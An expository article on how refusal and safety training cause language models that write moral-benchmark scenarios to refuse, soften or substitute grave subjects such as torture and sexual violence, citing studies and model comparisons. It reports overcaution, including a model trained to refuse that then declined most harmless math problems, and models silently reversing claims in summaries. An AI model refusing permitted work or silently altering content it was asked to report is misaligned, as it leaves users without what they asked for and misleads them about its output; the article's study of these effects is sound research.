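# Sanitized Content in Moral Scenarios Written by Refusal-Trained Language Models

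## Why language models write moral test cases

Researchers use moral benchmarks, which are collections of test cases, to examine how large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) judge right and wrong. These judgments matter in practice because people now ask the models for advice, and the advice can sway what they decide. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly let language models write the test cases as well. But companies train these models to decline or avoid harmful material, which includes much of what people judge morally, such as rape, torture, incest and fraud. The tests these models write may therefore lack some of the gravest cases.

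Most test cases pair a scenario, which is a short description of a situation that calls for a moral judgment or choice, with a label, which is the judgment somebody has attached to it. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who approaches a pedestrian crossing the street and can either slow down and wait or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. The label marks slowing down as the better action. To score a model, researchers show it the scenario and compare the action it picks with the label. Some scenarios have no agreed label. In another case from the paper, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Because no answer counts as correct, the researchers look at how strongly a model prefers one action.

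The generator is the model that writes the scenarios, and the evaluated model is the one being tested. They can be the same model.

### Where moral scenarios come from

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets and traces their scenarios and labels to four sources: the web, laypeople (mostly paid crowdworkers), scholars, and language models. It tracks scenarios and labels separately because they often come from different sources. The Scruples dataset, for instance, takes its scenarios from Reddit and some of its labels from crowdworkers. Many dataset builders also ask people to label scenarios written by language models. This improves the labels, but people can only judge the scenarios that the model wrote.

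The human sources also have weaknesses. Reddit posts are plentiful and cheap to collect, but the site's users are disproportionately young men in North America. Crowdworkers wrote most of ETHICS, a much-reused dataset meant to embody philosophical theories. Clausen and colleagues find that some of its items are closer to etiquette or common sense, such as whether it is wrong to talk loudly in a crowded cinema. Scholars write careful questionnaires and vignettes (short controlled stories for psychology experiments), but few of them.

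Moral Foundations Theory, which underlies many of these scholarly materials, holds that people everywhere share a few innate moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), which each culture develops in its own way. Sanctity, which researchers also call purity, covers sexual conduct, the body, disgust and the sacred. One dataset does not always supply all five concerns. The test set described in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, for care, fairness and loyalty, but on Reddit for purity and authority.

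Generating data with language models is already common. Clausen and colleagues list 45 datasets, 24 of which contain synthetic material. A model wrote new examples for 16 of these (scenarios or, in some datasets, answers to questions), altered existing examples for six, and supplied only labels for two.

### What researchers gain from generation

The most obvious reason to have language models write moral test cases is cost. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites a comparison from sentiment analysis, the task of sorting sentences into positive and negative. Paying people to label 3,000 sentences cost between $221 and $300 and took about 1,000 minutes. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced the same number for $14.37 in about 46 minutes. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for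 one trained on 3,000 human-labeled examples. The comparison didn't cover moral scenarios, but the saving there is probably larger, because a person takes longer to write a dilemma than to label a sentence.

Speed is another reason to use language models, along with cost. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reports interviews with 19 practitioners and ten experts in responsible AI. Some of the practitioners had only a few weeks to produce thousands of prompts and test models on them.

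In moral psychology, the main reason to use a language model may be control over the structure of the test cases. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, point out that large collections from the web or from crowdworkers are uneven in quality, while psychologists have written few controlled vignettes. To get both control and scale, they drew a diagram of the causes and effects in a dilemma and had GPT-4 fill in the story. In one story, an architect renovates a park, and residents temporarily can't use it. Each story has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the architect acts or fails to stop a colleague from acting. Fifty stories gave 400 test items.

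Synthetic test cases also help protect privacy. One practitioner in the interviews had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version. The same reasoning applies to moral dilemmas, because real accounts of them are often confessions. The protection is incomplete, since a model can reproduce private details from its training data.

The last motive is novelty. A model trained on a famous dilemma and people's responses to it may repeat their verdict without judging the case itself. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) shows how hard this is to avoid with web data. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their conduct. They then asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post came from that forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. A newly generated scenario has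 no published verdict for a model to repeat, although a generator trained on the forum may well retell its stories.

### What critics have said about generated scenarios

Clausen and colleagues grant that generation is fast and easy to direct, but they object that generated data may follow patterns of style, situation and verdict that natural text lacks, and that testing language models on the output of language models is circular. They find this circularity acceptable where a stated ethical theory fixes the right answer, but more troubling where researchers want to compare models with people, which most of the datasets attempt. They add that a generator may offer more variety than Reddit or crowdworkers do, but most likely brings in biases from its own training data.

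Their other main finding is that new datasets are built on old ones. By their table, 27 of the 45 belong to a network of datasets that borrow from one another. Much of this network goes back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which all rely mainly on Reddit and crowdwork. They say the "vast majority" of datasets descend from these three, which seems strong for 27 out of 45. Generated scenarios are now being reused too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used GPT-4o to write new variations on MoralChoice, the largely generated dataset of Scherrer and colleagues. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to rework the options in an earlier collection of dilemmas for AI systems. A subject missing from the original dataset will also be missing from those built on it unless somebody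 adds it.

Clausen and colleagues never discuss refusal by generators in their survey, even in the section on synthetic data. Their closest point is about bias, which they attribute to training data. Refusals, however, come mostly from a later stage of training, meant to change how the model behaves after it has learned from that data.

### Refusal training

Refusal training makes a model decline or avoid requests that its developer judges harmful. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and after this stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then change its behavior, usually by combining several methods. They train it on demonstrations, which are example conversations in which the assistant turns down a harmful request. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the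 preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers also write principles and have a model criticize, revise or rank answers by them, which replaces some of the rating that people would otherwise do.

Because these methods change probabilities rather than install a list of banned topics, their effect can spread from requests for harmful help to requests for harmless writing on a grim subject, such as a test scenario about child abuse. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* reports an example from an interview about safety testing. A practitioner had set one safety-trained model to probe another for stereotypes. When the model under test declined to produce any, the probing model praised it for declining, and the test broke down. For safety work, participants often switched to models they believed had no such training. The stereotype example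 is a single anecdote about simulated conversations, and it does not establish how often a model refuses to write a moral scenario.

### How a generated dataset comes about

Scherrer and colleagues describe how they built MoralChoice stage by stage. Most generated moral datasets are built in similar stages, and cases can drop out at each one.

1. Choose a theory or a list of topics. MoralChoice rests on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", which fall under two headings: do not cause harm and do not violate trust. Here content can go missing before any model has written a word, because a list of this kind has no heading for purity. Some builders supply no list at all. The main prompt in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) requests "a diverse set of morally charged real-life scenarios" and names no subjects, which leaves the selection to the generator's habits and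 to whatever examples accompany the prompt.

2. Write the prompt and the seed examples. For the ambiguous half of MoralChoice the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each rule, and showed the generator five at a time. Seeds have a strong pull. One practitioner in the interviews wanted prompts about a range of social identities and got answers that were all about tacos, because a single example had mentioned Mexican food. By the same logic, mild seeds will tend to give mild scenarios.

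3. Generate. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced 2,000 raw ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4, without examples, produced 1,142 clear-cut ones. This is the step at which refusal training acts directly: the generator may decline to write a scenario, write a milder one, or write about something safer. A content filter, a separate system that the model's provider runs, may also block the prompt or the output.

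4. Filter by machine. Scripts usually throw out duplicates and malformed outputs, and to a script a refusal is just another malformed output. Some builders also have a model score each item and reject the low scorers, a practice that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes for synthetic data in general. Fränken and colleagues mention preference models, the scoring models of preference training, as one such filter. If developers trained the scorer to favor harmless text, it could mark down a well-made scenario about torture. That is an inference from how such scorers work, not a measured effect.

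5. Review by hand. Scherrer and colleagues removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios from the 2,000 and ended with 680. Their main text has no breakdown of the 1,320 rejects by subject. The cut can be far smaller: *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) reports 514 generated scenarios and a final set of 472. Reviewers sometimes drop grave cases deliberately. In their second experiment Fränken and colleagues kept only scenarios whose harm and benefit people had rated as mild, since severe harm can drown out the effects they wanted to study. Others inspect only a sample. For *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), two annotators read 100 of 690 generated queries and checked that they sounded human and kept to the assigned dilemma. Such a check can catch a query that strayed from its topic, provided it falls in the sample.

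6. Label. Three annotators judged each clear-cut MoralChoice scenario, and the researchers dropped those that the annotators found ambiguous. After review and labeling, 687 of the 1,142 remained. The rule suits a test of clear-cut cases, but it removes the subjects on which people disagree, and some taboo subjects are probably among them.

### Why the loss is hard to see

A reader can recover some of the lost information from a paper's methods section, which will normally name the theory and may print the seeds. Losses during generation are harder to recover. Suppose a builder wants 1,000 scenarios, 100 of them about sexual violence. Of the first 100 requests on that subject, the generator refuses 60, answers 25 with a story about an unwelcome compliment at work, and writes 15 as asked. The script deletes the refusals and sends more requests until the file holds 1,000 rows. Every row is fluent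 and complete, but the stories about compliments are labeled as sexual violence, and the file doesn't record the 60 refusals.

Researchers often count refusals by the evaluated model because each one leaves a missing answer. Scherrer and colleagues noticed that some of the models they tested would not answer a small set of scenarios, so they changed the prompt to get answers and reported the percentage of refusals that remained. Their main text gives no such figure for the two models that generated the scenarios, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, and the 1,367 finished scenarios don't show whether these models wrote everything the researchers requested. To find out what a dataset lacks, someone has to know its target set, which is the range and proportions of cases the benchmark is meant to cover, and to have kept the outputs that the script discarded.

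## How refusal training changes what a model writes

Keeping the discarded outputs recovers only part of the loss. A dataset builder can count the scenarios missing because of refusals or a content filter. But when the model softens or substitutes material, or the training data lacked it, the model still produces a finished scenario, which leaves no gap to count.

### One request, five results

Suppose a builder sends a generator this request: "Write a four-sentence scenario in which a police officer tortures a suspect to get a confession. Name what the officer does and the permanent injury that results." The generator's output would depend on which kind of loss occurred.

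| Kind of loss | What comes back | How to recognize it in raw output |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology, a sentence declining to write about torture, and an offer to help with something else | There is no scenario, and the same opening words recur across many outputs |
| Softening | An officer "goes too far" while questioning a suspect, who leaves the station shaken | The subject is right, but the act has no name and the injury is gone |
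| Substitution | An officer learns that a colleague has claimed overtime he didn't work | The scenario is complete, but it contains neither torture nor a confession |
| Content filter | Nothing, or two sentences that break off | The provider's error message or status code marks the block, and the text has no apology |
| Absence from training data | A torture scene that could come from any television drama, with an injury that makes no medical sense | The model tries to comply, but the details stay generic or wrong however the builder words the request |

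The text alone doesn't always show which of these has happened. An empty row may be a blocked output or a network failure, so the log has to include the provider's status code. A scene may be vague because the model softened it or because the model didn't know the details. To tell which, a researcher can give the opening of the same story to a version of the model from before refusal training, if the developer has released one. If that version also writes a generic scene, ignorance is the more likely explanation.

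Real replies also mix the categories. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes a reply to a user who asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The reply treats this as cutting off the city's resources, which is softening. It then answers a different question by suggesting that the player give up one of their own cities so that an opponent can't take it, and it adds a warning about promoting violence. The paper's judge, a language model, classed the reply as normal, meaning that it was not a refusal.

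### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

A generator may decline to write a harmless scenario about torture partly because some training data rewards declining to write fiction. *SAFER* (2025) reproduces a preference-training example in which a user requests a story that links offensive character traits to a French accent. The preferred answer declines, and the rejected answer is a story about a boastful Frenchman. Other pairs reward complying with the request. When a user wants tips for a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*, the preferred answer gives them and the rejected one apologizes. A model trained on such pairs has to learn from the examples which requests to decline.

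A refusal-trained model may misjudge which requests to refuse because a harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the entire request, including "can you help me" and "create a video", with a refusal. The researchers use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that a model has learned to associate with refusing.

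To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from requests in a safety training set while keeping everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o also reworded each cleaned request three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers then took a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, that had been altered to rarely refuse, and trained it to refuse the original harmful requests. In one run, the training data contained only refusals. In another, the data also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

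| Harmless test requests | Before training | After refusals only | After the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned version of the harmful request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training on the mixture, the model refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful original, as the account of triggers predicts. It also refused requests with no visible connection to harm. In a further test with about 22,000 ordinary examples in the mixture, it refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems, none of which it had refused before. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, it refused about 1% of the math problems. This is good evidence that the triggers matter, because only the harmless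 examples had changed. However, the model now complied with 8% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1.4%.

These figures show how refusal spreads, but they are weak evidence of how far it has spread in commercial generators, because no company would release a model that refuses 96% of math problems. The researchers counted refusals by keywords and did not test requests for moral scenarios. But a request for a scenario about torture shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help with torture, so it should be close to the triggers. The words "write a story in which" may themselves be a trigger, because people sometimes disguise harmful requests as fiction and safety training sets probably include some of these requests.

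The repetitive wording of refusals may add to the problem. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five words of two small open models' replies to 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to normal requests but over 20% of replies to harmful ones. One of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, began half of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information".

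They then trained a model on harmful requests with three kinds of target: one fixed refusal, one fixed unrelated sentence, and a safe reply written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast. Within about 100 training steps it reproduced either one almost word for word, even for harmful requests it had never seen. The gradient norms, which measure the size of the corrections to the model, were also similar for the two fixed targets (59 and 54), compared with 7 for the tailored replies. Learning a stock refusal is therefore much like learning to repeat any fixed sentence, and the model needs only a rough signal that the request is harmful.

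The study is about why models forget their refusals in later training, so applying it to harmless requests is an inference. A reply that does not depend on the details of a request also does not depend on the details that make it harmless, such as that the reader will judge the torture rather than carry it out. Because such replies are so similar, dataset builders can find most outright refusals by counting repeated openings.

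### Refusal rates for hateful text

Few projects report how often their generators refused. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so for hate speech generated to train programs that detect it. Three models each received 3,400 direct requests for hateful text about 34 identity groups. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused 100%. All three are older models, and the requests were not for moral scenarios. The refusal rate for scenarios should be lower, because hate speech is harmful in itself, while a scenario describes a hateful act so that somebody can judge it. These figures don't show how much lower it would be.

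The project's experience with counting refusals applies more directly. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" caught the open refusals in the main dataset, which came from eight generators. A second filter looked for remarks about being a language model, disclaimers attached to otherwise compliant text, and passages that discussed hate speech in the abstract. It flagged another 8.6% of outputs, from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude, all of which would have stayed in a dataset filtered only by key phrases. The paper gives the same total of valid samples before and after this filter, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

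### From refusing to softening

OpenAI has since moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught a model which requests to answer and which to decline. The new training grades the response instead, and the model learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that stays within the rules, and a refusal that offers alternatives. For instance, a question about how car thieves work may get a broad overview of well-known methods.

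During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries out answers and receives scores for them, each answer to a safety-related request earns the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user wanted or by offering a good alternative. To see what this could do to the torture scenario, suppose that a full version is perfectly helpful (h = 1) but the grader considers it a borderline violation (s = 0.4). It earns 0.4. A vague version that is less helpful (h = 0.7) and entirely safe (s = 1) earns 0.7, so training favors the vague version. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the grader. OpenAI's rules on wrongdoing are mainly about practical help, so a scenario without instructions might count as entirely safe, and then the full version would win.

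Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training methods on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT requests, including requests for erotic content and hate speech. The new method made the models' safe answers more helpful. They didn't measure whether it makes fiction milder, but it rewards partial answers and redirection where the old method rewarded refusal. A low refusal rate from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence that the builder got the content they requested.

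Some safety rules explicitly provide for softened replies. A policy reproduced in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lets the system answer a request for more explicit sexual material with either a refusal or a "toned-down version". For its experiments, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instructed a model to soften replies by replacing specifics with generalities, implying a harmful tactic without naming it, and turning the draft's instructions into description. Readers can check generated scenarios for the same three changes. For example, "The officer goes too far" replaces a specific act with a generality.

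### Why softening is harder to detect

A reader can recognize a refusal without seeing the builder's request, but recognizing softening requires comparing the scenario with a specific request. If the builder asked only for "a scenario about police misconduct", a story about a rude officer is a fair answer. Softening also comes in degrees, so detecting it requires rating severity rather than answering yes or no. Softened scenarios also lack the stock phrases that can be used to search for refusals.

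Summaries make the problem easier to study because the source text fixes what the output should contain. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. The models' only task was to summarize the document. Every model reported the claim faithfully less often in the contradicting version, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points.

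Refusal counts can mislead, as two models' results on safety-related documents show. These documents covered topics such as health misinformation and social bias. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the document's claim in 6.2% of summaries after training on demonstrations and in 46.9% after preference training, while visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents and silently reversed only 1.3%. The two models failed in these ways on a similar share of the documents, but a refusal count would have shown only Claude's failures.

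Reversing a false medical claim is very different from toning down a story. On historical, moral and political claims, about which the models held no firm belief, every model gave a faithful summary at least 86.6% of the time when simply asked for one. The study therefore shows that training can make models change content on a large scale without saying so, but it is not evidence that they rewrite all moral content.

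### *Too Good to be Bad*

The most direct test of how models write wicked characters comes from role-play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, started from an existing collection of scenes with fictional characters and had Gemini 2.5 Pro place each character on one of four moral levels:

1. Moral paragons are virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
2. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods.
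3. Egoists put their own interests above everything else and manipulate others, without necessarily being malicious.
4. Villains actively try to harm others or cause chaos, like the young king Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*.

Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals in the full collection. For the test set the researchers therefore drew 200 characters from each level, 800 in all, from 325 scenes. They gave each model a character's profile and the scene and told it to play the part as an expert actor. A language model then listed every point at which the performance departed from the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

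S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns that the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances for their extra chances to go wrong.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed-but-good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Scores fall only another 0.09 points from egoists to villains, so the models' difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than cruelty. The pattern held whether the researchers addressed the model in the first or third person, and with step-by-step reasoning on or off.

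They also noticed that models tend to replace subtle malice with crude aggression. In one scene, a scheming queen, Maeve, tries to get into the tower of a suspicious king, Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, with open insults from her and physical threats from him. GLM-4.6, which had the best score for villains, wrote a guarded exchange of smiles and provocations. This finding comes from a qualitative reading, illustrated by this scene, so it is less certain than the scores.

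If this holds for scenarios, a search for violent words would miss the loss, because the softened version may contain more of them. Many serious wrongs depend on subtlety. A model might well handle a scenario about a man who yells at his wife but spoil one about a man who gradually cuts her off from her friends, which tests something different.

*ToxiLab* (2024) found something similar in short toxic texts that six open models wrote to train content filters. Gemma refused to write hate speech. When models complied, their text was often too blunt and obvious to resemble what people post. GPT-4 had also gone through refusal training but wrote with more nuance than the best open model, so some of the bluntness may come from a lack of skill.

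### Did safety training cause it?

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which they think suppresses deceit and selfishness even in fiction. Their main evidence is that models lost more points on characters with negative traits (an average of 3.41) than on those with neutral (3.23) or positive ones (3.16), and that the Claude models, which they single out as strongly safety-trained, did poorly as villains although they rank high for ordinary conversation. In the villain ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth of 18 and Claude Opus 4.1 sixteenth.

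The paper's tables fit the safety-training explanation only loosely. Safety training should not discourage a model from portraying loyalty, yet villains described as loyal drew an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. Even among the moral paragons, loyal characters drew 3.43. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lowest on villains, below every Claude model, and the paper offers no evidence that these two had the strictest safety training.

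Other explanations are possible. Any writer may find a manipulator harder to play than a hero, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows and what each wants the others to believe. Villains are also rare in the collection of scenes, and if they are equally rare in the models' training data, the models have had fewer examples to learn from. The scores come from a language model, which may score villains differently from heroes.

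To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have two versions of the same model play the same 800 characters, with identical training except that one version's training left out the safety data. If safety training causes the drop in scores from paragons to villains, the drop should be smaller for that version. Yi and colleagues instead tested finished models from different companies, which differ in size, training data and much else, so their attribution of the drop to safety training remains a plausible hypothesis.

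Zahraei and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in their study of summaries. After the demonstration stage, a small Tulu 3 model trained without safety data had a gap of 3.8 points between welcome and unwelcome claims, compared with 6.3 for the standard version. In a separate controlled run without safety data, the gap still reached about 20 points after preference training. So safety data can add to the silent changes, but much of the change comes from other parts of training. If the same is true of villains, which nobody has shown, removing the safety data would restore only some of their lost malice.

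### Flatter and friendlier fiction

Research on ordinary fiction suggests a similar effect, and the cause is just as uncertain. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at various points and had four versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, continue them. The versions were the base model and the model after each of three successive training stages: training on demonstrations, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A classifier labeled the main emotion in each sentence.

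| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final model wrote less than half as much. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage, so the training did not reduce every emotion equally. Li and colleagues didn't examine the training data and don't settle on a cause. They list several possibilities, including raters who prefer conventional stories and training examples that are mostly businesslike prose, but safety data is not among them.

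How far a model overshoots also seems to vary. The researchers checked three other model families by adding the shares for conflict and for surprise or curiosity, which total about 41% in the human stories. The total fell from 67.6% before this later training to 38.9% after it in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma-3-12B. All three ended closer to the human level than they began, while OLMo overshot the most, ending at about 20%. In moral scenarios, emotion also doesn't measure severity, because a sentence can report a murder in a neutral tone.

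Smaller findings suggest that the plots are gentler too. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which model-written stories were more uniformly positive and less intense than human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) examined science fiction and found that characters written by models were on better terms with one another than characters written by people. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined GPT-4o-mini's stories about many countries and found much the same plot everywhere, in which a protagonist resolves the conflict by organizing the community. Such an ending would be a defect in a moral dilemma because it removes the choice that the reader has to judge.

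Preference training likely also makes scenarios milder, for reasons unrelated to harm. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models, which score outputs in preference training, tend to score stories by language models higher than stories by people, even when the human story is better. Training with such a reward model would pull a generator toward the style that models already have. A builder therefore can't conclude from mild scenarios alone that refusal training made them mild, and switching to a generator that refuses less may not help much.

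### Material missing from the training data

The losses described so far come mostly from the later stages of training, but developers can also change the text from which a model first learns. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for SafeLM, a small research model. They had language models score web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained a classifier on such scores to filter the rest. Deleting every harmful page would have removed useful history and science, so they had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite many of these pages. They instructed it, among other things, to make each sentence safe when read by itself.

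One example is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes the three victims and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture and a parent explains that some people "did very hurtful things to others". The parent mentions lynching and racism, but the opening of the conversation omits the place, the date, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. The souvenirs arguably make the case so morally revealing because they show that ordinary people treated a murder as entertainment.

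The researchers turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. Together with their other measures, this cut the share of attacks that produced harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. They did not test how well SafeLM writes about grave wrongs. A model that has read mainly softened accounts of an event will probably write a softened account, and rewording the prompt can't draw out facts the model never learned. Comparing such a model with an earlier version of itself wouldn't reveal the problem, because its training included the refusals and softened texts from the start.

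## Which subjects models avoid

Models avoid some subjects more than others. One model may write a stabbing in full but stop before a sex scene, and another may mock one king but refuse to mock a second. To predict what a dataset will lack, its builder can look at the rules that companies and governments have set and at tests of what models write. In the tests covered in this section, researchers asked for poems, protest flyers, scenes from novels, opinions and copied encyclopedia text, but never for moral scenarios, so we can only infer how their figures apply to those.

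### The written rules

A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a model. AI companies also publish documents on how they want the model to respond. These documents matter more to dataset builders, who are unlikely to break a usage policy but may well find that a model declines to write what they ask for.

OpenAI's document of this kind is the Model Spec. The first version, introduced in *Introducing the Model Spec*, had a flat rule against "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. In February 2025 OpenAI replaced that rule with three tiers, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

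| Tier | Examples | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Nothing, not even rework a text that the user supplies |
| Restricted | Hazardous information, sensitive personal data | Rework a text that the user supplies |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | Write it in appropriate contexts, or rework the user's text |

The provision for reworking helps a builder who already has grim material written by people, because a model may translate or shorten a text that it would be less likely to write from scratch.

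OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. It reorganizes the guidance around five values, including minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the whole "philosophically and practically similar", so the three tiers are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's intentions. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

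Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, and the current version dates from January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution leaves more to the model's judgment, so it is probably harder to predict from the text whether Claude will write a given scene.

Companies' general statements of purpose are a poor guide to which subjects their models avoid. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, aims to "maximize" user control, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, similarly promise safe use "while maximizing your control". Yet in one ranking of how willingly companies' models help with controversial speech, described below, xAI comes first and OpenAI sixteenth.

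In China, the government sets many of the rules about what models can say. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires models to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Regulators can then audit how the models answer sensitive questions.

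### Sexual ethics

Some moral questions about sex depend on details such as who knew what, which words the people used, and whether somebody stopped when asked. Examples include whether a man rapes his wife if she agrees to sex only because he has threatened to take the children, whether secretly removing a condom is assault, and whether a psychotherapist may sleep with a patient whose treatment ended two years ago. A writer who skips the sexual encounter leaves out the facts that the reader needs to judge the case.

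OpenAI's written rules now allow more sexual content than ChatGPT does. Under the 2025 tiers, only sexual content involving minors is prohibited in every context. Eight months later, the company said it would start to loosen ChatGPT's limits too, according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. It then postponed this "adult mode" several times. By September 2026 the plan had no launch date and the old limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

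A scenario about consent doesn't have to be erotic, so even the stricter rules allow it. But a model trained to refuse erotica may also refuse to write a sober account of a rape. Child abuse is probably the hardest case. A story about a teacher who learns that a pupil is being abused by her stepfather needs no sexual description, but the request comes close to the one category that OpenAI prohibits outright.

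The most useful comparison is *NSFW Model Testing Details*, from Novelcrafter, a company that sells software for novelists. Its staff tested seven models in June 2026. They built a small novel for each kind of content, with background notes on the characters and setting, and had each model write a scene from it. They used the software's ordinary prompt and didn't try to get around any limits. They recorded whether the model wrote the scene freely, wrote it only with extra guidance, avoided the content by softening or skipping it, or refused. Refusals include requests that a filter blocked.

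| Model | Sexual content, mild | Sexual content, moderate | Violence, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With guidance | Freely | With guidance |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With guidance | Avoided | Avoided |
| DeepSeek 4 Flash | Freely | With guidance | Avoided |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Freely | Refused or blocked | Freely |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoided | Avoided | Freely |
| Grok 4.3 | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
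| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Freely | With guidance | With guidance |

Few moral scenarios require the moderate level, which describes sexual acts in detail. The mild level, which mentions sexual situations without detail and may fade to black, is closer to what a moral scenario needs, but GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 avoided the content even at that level.

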